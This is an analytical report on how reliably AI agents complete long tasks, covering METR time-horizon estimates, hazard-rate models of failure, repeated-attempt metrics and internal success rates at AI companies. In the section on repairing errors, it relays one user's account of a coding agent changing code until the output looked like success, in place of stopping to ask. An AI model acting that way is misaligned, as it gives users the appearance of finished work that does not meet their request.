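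METR does not publish a 99% horizon, for the practical reasons given earlier, but it expects one to follow a similar trend. GPT-5's fitted curve would put its 99% horizon at about 29 seconds, roughly 1/280 of its 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take 8.1 doublings, or about two and a half years at the latest growth rate. The extrapolation is unreliable because it assumes that an agent's success rate approaches 100% on short tasks. If the scoring program were broken for 2% of the tasks at every length, no agent could score above 98%, and a 99% horizon would not exist.

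### Guessed times and disputed curves

Experts estimated the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks because METR had no measured times for them or judged the times invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded. Measured times are rarer for long tasks, and METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks it expects to take eight hours or more. In the November update, most of the human times are estimates.

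An error in the task lengths can change the horizons without changing the growth rate. If every task really took twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the percentage error differed between short and long tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters by allowing for the small number of human attempts, the failures that METR leaves out and the tasks with guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, as including the uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

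If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its estimate of how fast time horizons are growing would be too low. Those people would finish the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the hard tasks would look too short. Horizons for recent models would then be too low relative to those for older models. This possible bias has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

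The choice of curve also affects the estimates. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted constants from becoming too large. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours in February, and Cotra gave a figure of 12 hours two days after the correction. The correction was small compared with the uncertainty, but it shows how much an estimate near the edge of the task suite can depend on a technical setting.

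More fundamentally, each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If so, a steady exponential rise in the time horizon does not by itself show steady progress in ability.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that can rise at different rates but never falls. All the models share the same curve, so its shape reflects the tasks rather than any one model.

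The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In a second version, Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions at the same time. Each task has its own difficulty, which depends on its length, its family and chance. The method also allows a model's attempts at the same task to resemble each other more than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. Both versions predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

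The flat stretch may explain why some older models' horizons changed so much. When success rates hardly vary with task length, a small change in an agent's score changes its horizon a lot. GPT-4's horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and both values are within the flat stretch. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with METR's old testing software and 6.0 minutes with the new one on the same tasks.

It may also have exaggerated the recent acceleration. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so the trend since then includes a period when small improvements in ability could produce large increases in the horizon. But rapid growth continued beyond 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled every three months or slightly more, in a range where, according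 to the spline, doublings represent roughly equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and none of their models uses release dates.

### Comparing agents with fallible people

METR's method counts an agent's failures but leaves out human ones. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time may therefore seem half as dependable as a human expert, even though people also fail at these tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that no human succeeded at some of them. A fairer comparison would use the success rate of people attempting the same tasks.

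Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish it in two hours, and two work for two hours and fail. METR would record it as a two-hour task, though the group worked eight hours in total, or four hours per success. An agent that succeeded on half of its attempts would be as reliable as these people. On a five-minute task that almost everyone completes, the same 50% success rate would be far below the human rate.

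ErnestScribbler's reanalysis took failed human attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, and this makes tasks look too short because the people who failed would probably have taken longer than those who succeeded. The increase is about half a doubling, which is small compared with the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

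The comparison could also be too generous to agents. METR's contractors were new to each project and were trying to work quickly. An employee who knows the system and can ask colleagues for help would probably fail less often, and is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to hand over the work. The human data are thinnest for long tasks, where human failure rates matter most.

Even good data on human success rates would not give a human equivalent of pass^k. An agent can attempt a task six times from the same starting point with no memory of earlier attempts, but a person who has done a task once will find it easier the second time. Evaluators can measure how often different people succeed at the same task, or how often one person succeeds at different tasks of similar length, but neither measurement shows how consistently one person would succeed at the same task if they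 could start afresh each time.

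## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time regardless of what happened before. It completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the task about 90% of the time, even though the two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

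Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can manage. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s is the required success rate, the number of steps H satisfies p^H = s, which gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, the task length H is 69 steps when the per-step success rate p is 0.99, and 693 steps when p is 0.999. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles H, so H doubles when an agent improves from 99% to 99.5% per step, and doubles again when it reaches 99.75%. On a benchmark of short tasks, each improvement raises the score by less than the last, so progress can seem to slow while H grows exponentially.

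The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step, that they are independent, and that the agent never corrects them. None of these assumptions holds for real agents.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's tasks, with minutes of human time in place of steps. Ord borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. An agent's hazard rate is the chance that it makes a fatal error in the next minute of task length, given that it has made none so far. If the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, the success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length:

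success rate at length t = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is the 50% time horizon, which in this model is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task therefore has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

To find the horizon at some other success rate q, set the formula equal to q and solve for t:

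horizon at q = T50 × log₂(1/q)

For q = 0.8, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by roughly ten. A factor of 69 is 6.1 doublings. If horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon did. At the growth rate in METR's November 2026 update, the lag would be 22 months.

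Ord judged that this curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable constant per agent instead of two. He did not formally compare the two curves, and he presented the model as a baseline for measuring departures.

### Where the half-life model fails

The half-life model can be tested by comparing an agent's 80% and 50% horizons, because it predicts that the first will always be 0.32 times the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the estimates. GPT-5's first published horizons were 25 and 137 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

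GPT-5's result alone does not refute the half-life model, because the predicted 44 minutes is well inside the confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon. But the other AI models' horizons, compared earlier, differ from the half-life model's predictions in the same direction. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it predicts.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, accepts this and adopts a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

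success rate at length t = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A reanalysis of METR's data found k below 1 for every AI model, with most values around 0.6. GPT-5's published horizons correspond to a k of about 0.67. The value for humans was 0.37, so their success rates fall more slowly than the AI models' on very long tasks.

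METR's curve fits slightly better than the new formula. The two agree in the middle of the range but diverge at the extremes, where there is little data. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A hazard rate that falls during each task is only one possible explanation. Ord had already noted another in a footnote to his first paper. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and the average success rate over easy and hard tasks then falls more slowly than any half-life curve, even if the hazard rate is constant within every task.

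Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 22 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 36 minutes. The average success rate then matches both of GPT-5's published horizons. The last column shows the success rate if every task had a half-life of 137 minutes.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
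| 25 minutes | 99% | 62% | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 93% | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 69% | 0% | 34% | 3% |

On long tasks, almost all successes come from the easy kind, so the average success rate looks like that of an agent that becomes less likely to fail the longer it works. This fits GPT-5's repeated attempts, described earlier, in which it always solved some tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved others.

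Mixing may also account for some of the difference between people and agents. Ord observed that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's figure of 6.25% comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, not with each additional 90 minutes.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but the human results also combine people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

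Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to determine how the hazard rate changes within a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon on METR's curve, the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is below that threshold, but Zhao's own fit to METR's data implies a ratio of about 0.29, so it is uncertain whether GPT-5 is below the threshold.

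### What repeated attempts add

Attempting each task more than once helps separate these explanations. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard rate. To succeed twice at a one-hour task, an agent has to avoid failure for two hours in total at that rate, which is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The 50% horizon for pass^2 should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard rate rises during a task, failure is more likely in the second hour than in a repeat of the first, so the pass^2 horizon should be more than half. If the hazard rate falls, it should be less than half.

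Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the pass^2 horizon was about 70% of the ordinary horizon on the newer task suite and 76% on the original suite, according to the median estimates. Taken at face value, these results mean the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. On the newer suite, nine of the ten models had confidence intervals that excluded a constant hazard rate. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did, so the evidence is fragile.

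The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task with another hour added. A longer task may be harder from the start, because it involves more files, more requirements and a larger system to understand. Zhao checked this with a chain of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step task, it got them right in 573 of 800.

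The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Doubling its task from 48 to 96 steps lowered its success on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists in the instructions caused about half of this drop. They caused most of the drop for Qwen, even though they added only 144 tokens.

The end results of METR's tasks don show whether an agent becomes more error-prone as it works or finds every part of a long task harder. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers record whether each attempt is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Until they do, the half-life model is a useful approximation near an agent's 50% horizon, but a poor basis for claims about 99% reliability or about why agents fail.

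### Repairing errors and repeating them

An agent that makes many mistakes can still complete long tasks if it repairs them. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps contain a fatal error. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

METR's researchers saw this ability improve between generations of models. When they read a sample of failed attempts for their original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they found that GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had not worked, while a later model was much better at changing course. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues used it to train agents, whose advantage over their base models was largest after the researchers had inserted a wrong action.

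An agent must notice an error before it can repair it, and the hardest errors to notice are mistaken beliefs about the task itself. A commenter in tdko's thread described asking coding agents to display information that did not yet exist at that stage of the program. GPT-5 kept changing the code until the result looked like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked. This is one user's impression, but it illustrates how an agent can fix each visible fault while moving away from what the user wanted.

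Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

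Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their main problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

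Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models trained to reason before answering avoided it. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

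Removing earlier turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning, but this can hurt performance when those turns contain information the agent needs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances up to date. Success fell faster with task length when the models received a shortened history than when they received the full one.

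In another of Mittal's tasks, the agent had to follow a chain of hidden links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. If the risk per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16. Of three simple descriptions, a constant risk per step fit best in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the long attempts to 44% in the last third.

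### What newer models have changed

Reasoning greatly increased the number of steps that models could carry out. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words that models could add up at once and still be correct at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

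If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Both are right on more than 99.8% of steps, yet GPT-5 can handle 18 times as many steps. The task is much simpler than real work, where an agent has to choose its own steps, so doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long projects.

Reasoning does not remove every effect of length. Both models in Zhao's experiments used reasoning but still did worse on the same early steps when the task was longer. On METR's tasks, Ord found that newer models had a lower hazard rate at every point but about the same k, so their success rates still fell in much the same way as tasks got longer. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an exception. METR's first estimates of its horizons correspond to a k of about 0.43, close to the human value, but those estimates were very uncertain.

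### Reliability over task duration

Most benchmarks that repeat attempts do not compare tasks of different lengths. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compares 396 tasks in four groups, based on how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each group has 33 tasks in each of three domains: software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 attempts in total.

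The Reliability Decay Curve, one of four measures the study introduces, is pass^k in each duration group, although the curves Khanal and colleagues plot show pass@1. With the standard scaffold, average pass@1 was 76% on the shortest tasks, 60% and 51% on the next two groups, and 52% on the longest.

The Graceful Degradation Score gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completes. The table gives the average for the ten models.

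| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30 min–2 h | Over 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software engineering and hardly changed in document processing. The number of actions probably explains much of this difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent can read a long file in one call. A software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person is therefore an unreliable guide to how many chances an agent has to fail.

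The averages also combine models with very different results. On software tasks longer than 30 minutes, Kimi K2.5 had a pass@1 of 82% and Llama 3.3 70B had 12%, though Llama reached 68% on web research tasks of the same length.

The Variance Amplification Factor is the variance in success rates across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. It was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the rest. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of capability, but it follows largely from the average success rates. If an agent either solves a task or does not, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, and this is small when p is near 0 or 1. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded 93.9% of the time on tasks of up to 30 minutes and 83.2% of the time on longer ones. Those two figures alone give a ratio of 2.4, close to the published 2.6.

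The fourth measure, the Meltdown Onset Point, is meant to detect when an agent stops working coherently. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which is zero if they all use the same tool and rises as they spread over more tools. An agent counts as melting down when this entropy rises above 1.711 bits. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, at 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to more ambitious strategies. But an agent can cross the threshold only by using at least four different tools in five calls, since three tools used equally give only 1.585 bits, and switching tools that often may be sensible. An agent stuck repeating one call has an entropy of zero, so it never counts as melting down.

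Khanal and colleagues also conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which take a person up to 5 minutes, and 22.2% of those that take 30 minutes to 2 hours. They expected 33% on the longer tasks because they assumed that these have four times as many steps. If the number of steps is instead proportional to human time, the longer tasks have at least six times as many, and the expected rate is at most 19%, which is below the observed rate.

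For the best models, success falls much more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, which take humans at least 24 times as long. With a constant hazard rate, it would have succeeded on at most 17% of the longest tasks. However, the human times are mainly estimates, and these tasks are probably easier than METR's. GPT-5, a stronger model, succeeded only about half the time on METR tasks that take humans a little over two hours.

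Many of the failures on long tasks came early. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues see this as evidence that one error leads to another, but it fits at least as well with Zhao's finding that long tasks can be harder from the start.

The second scaffold let agents write notes that stayed in view for the rest of the task. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, it did not improve any model's partial-credit score, and it lowered the scores of six of the ten models. Writing the notes used up steps, and the growing notes took up space in the model's input.

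Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short segments. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. Splitting alone would not achieve this, because every segment has to succeed, and five segments with a 92.9% success rate would all succeed only 69% of the time. But if a perfect verifier checked each segment and the agent could retry a failed one once, each segment would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole task 97.5%.

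Restarting a long task partway through may also reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the model's error rate on those steps fell to about its level on short tasks. In real work, someone would first have to know that the intermediate result was correct.

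## How often agents succeed in real research work

On METR's benchmark, the best agents of late 2026 succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week. At OpenAI, agents working without help succeeded slightly less than half the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The OpenAI figure is closer to what an employer would want to know, but it is harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and an AI system judges the results.

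### OpenAI's estimates

The workplace figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares of delegated tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
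| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company measured success at that time. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the new figures do not continue the September charts.

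Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. If a fifth of the tasks had no clear outcome and agents completed 46% of the rest, the rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also more like benchmark tasks, so counting only those would make agents look better than they are at research as a whole.

The classifier's mistakes matter most when agents are reliable. If it misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true success rate of 45% would appear as 46%, but a true rate of 87.5% would appear as 80%.

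An agent that needs help has not necessarily failed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a 25% success rate on one kind of coding as agents failing 75% of the time, but the 25% covers only work done without intervention. Some of the other attempts may have succeeded after a single correction from a researcher. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, their success rate with assisted tasks included was above 70%.

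The distinction also helps explain OpenAI's claim in the September report that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim describes what the system could achieve with a person available to steer it. It can be true even if agents fail or need help on most tasks that take a single working day.

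### What researchers choose to delegate

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. Even 79% is modest for monitoring, because an agent with an independent 79% chance of success on each of ten runs would get all ten right only 9% of the time.

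Agents also seem to be good at troubleshooting. According to the September report, posts fell in one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical support. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning, by contrast, made up a minimal share of the agents' output, so the overall success rates are weak evidence of how well agents plan.

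Success rates differ so much between kinds of task that a change in what researchers delegate can look like an improvement in the agents. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, shifting a quarter of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 13.5 percentage points, even if the agents did not improve. The same kind of shift would have to involve 43% of two-to-four-hour tasks to account for the whole 23-point rise in their success rate.

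A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but researchers can also learn which requests tend to succeed and choose more carefully within each kind of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices could both have contributed. The success rate could also understate the improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder tasks of the same estimated length. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before.

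Researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, although EconoTimes lists a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months.

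An agent that succeeds half the time can still be valuable if a researcher can quickly recognise and discard its failures. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI. Some may give several agents the same task and keep the best result. Each discarded attempt could then lower the measured success rate, even though the researcher got what they wanted.

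### Google's figures

Google released comparable data in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, the model whose risks it assesses in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

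Google's 12% figure measures how independently agents work, not how often they succeed. An engineer who corrects one line of a large AI-written change has contributed to it, even though the agent wrote most of it. Google's figure also covers changes to production code, while OpenAI's 46% covers delegated research tasks, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's agents are better.

The companies' 80% horizons are closer together. Faisal puts OpenAI's at 16 minutes and Google's at 9. Naam's ratios, discussed next, also imply 9 minutes for Google.

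### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that these internal figures contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. At 80% success, the horizon that benchmarks imply is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmark evaluators' need for tasks that a program can score, which are tidier than ordinary work.

The benchmark side of the comparison uses the conversion described earlier, which estimates a model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This works even for models that METR has not tested directly.

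The workplace side needs the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI's two October figures are enough to reproduce its horizon with METR's formula:

1. The midpoints of the two bands, using geometric means, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart.
2. The log-odds of success are −0.16 at 46% and −0.62 at 35%, so β, the fall per doubling, is 0.46.
3. The log-odds at 80% are 1.39. That is 1.55 above the value at 2.8 hours, or 3.4 doublings (1.55/0.46).
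4. Halving 2.8 hours 3.4 times gives about 16 minutes, which matches Faisal's figure.

The matching benchmark horizons, as worked out earlier, are about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google.

Naam also makes a comparison using the best model available on 1 September instead of matching models to each company. This gives a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones. The lower ratios of 33 and 41 are the better test of whether benchmarks predict workplace performance, because the larger ones also reflect differences between models or errors in a forecast.

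Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Estimates from the method above fit that pattern. Between March and October, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. This would mean that agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

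That conclusion is fragile because the 16-minute figure is extrapolated far below the data's two-hour lower limit. If agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. A two-point error in either direction in March would put that month's horizon anywhere from 6 to 22 minutes. The two bands alone are not enough to determine whether the 80% horizon grew quickly, slowly or not at all.

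The comparison at 50% is more reliable because it does not depend on a long extrapolation. The internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes lies just inside the range of the data. METR's benchmark horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, is 18 times as long, although the models may not match exactly.

### How much the objections explain

Naam responds to three objections: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible.

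The conversion from ECI is uncertain. METR's own results provide a rough check. For most earlier models, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, the latest 80% horizon would be roughly seven to ten hours, close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. But METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 had a ratio of 14, which would put the latest 80% horizon under three hours and shrink the gap with OpenAI's internal figure from 33-fold to about 11-fold.

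Errors in the human completion times would not fully explain the gap either. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even if such an error had made the benchmark horizon 2.3 times too long, a 14-fold gap would remain.

A larger difference may come from whose speed the evaluators use to measure a task's length. METR times professionals who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, the same task will count as shorter. For example, if insiders worked four times as fast as newcomers, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would be about an hour long on METR's scale, and the gap would fall to about eightfold.

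Impossible tasks could also account for much of the gap. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make an idea work that never will. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents could succeed on at most 80% of them at any length. Their October success rates on the possible tasks would be 57.5% and 44%, which gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a gap of about 12-fold.

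Impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the benchmark horizon of nine hours applied to OpenAI's possible tasks, agents would complete at least 80% of the possible tasks that take four to eight hours. They completed 35% of all tasks of that length, so at least 56% would have to be impossible. The gap may have several smaller causes rather than a single one.

The objection about Anthropic applies to Naam's larger ratios, which use the best model from any company, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's own models do so much worse at OpenAI than benchmarks imply. Anthropic's agents may still be more dependable at work.

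Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself. This measure doesn't establish how often agents succeed, because an agent could lead a task and still need several corrections.

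METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's benchmark performance on clearly defined tasks was improving at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judges that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even unreliable agents could speed up progress if researchers can catch their failures with little effort.

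### Work that needs judgment

METR has evidence that automatic scoring makes agents look more capable than they would be at work. Agents' success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Tests can check whether a program gives the right output, but a colleague also has to read the code, maintain it and fit it into a larger system. Code that passes every test counts as a success on a benchmark even if someone would have to spend an hour cleaning it up.

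This kind of shortfall matters most at high success rates. If reviewers accepted three quarters of the work that passed the tests, an agent that passed two thirds of the time would still succeed half the time. But even an agent that always passed would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks also cap the success rate. Both effects could help explain why the gap between benchmark and workplace performance seems larger at 80% than at 50%.

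METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks where judgment matters more than correct code. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The strength of this result depends on how many designs they scored. If none of ten designs were useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with about 3% if none of a hundred were.

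In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models with that weakness would also verify such work poorly, so a person would have to choose among repeated attempts.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans with all the ideas the interviews covered. An agent can contribute a valuable idea even if its judgment isn't good on average, because a researcher can ignore the bad suggestions and needs only one good one.

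A recent example from mathematics shows how much checking such output can need. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, including machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI, which cites the project's revision history. The errors were found quickly, but in work with less definite answers, such as choosing a research direction, a mistake might go unnoticed for months.

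### From single attempts to reliable capability

At OpenAI in October, agents failed or needed help with about two thirds of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. No plausible error in the classifier is large enough to change the conclusion that they were not dependable without supervision. A nine-hour horizon at 80% success on a benchmark therefore does not mean that a company can give an agent a day's work and expect a finished result four times out of five.

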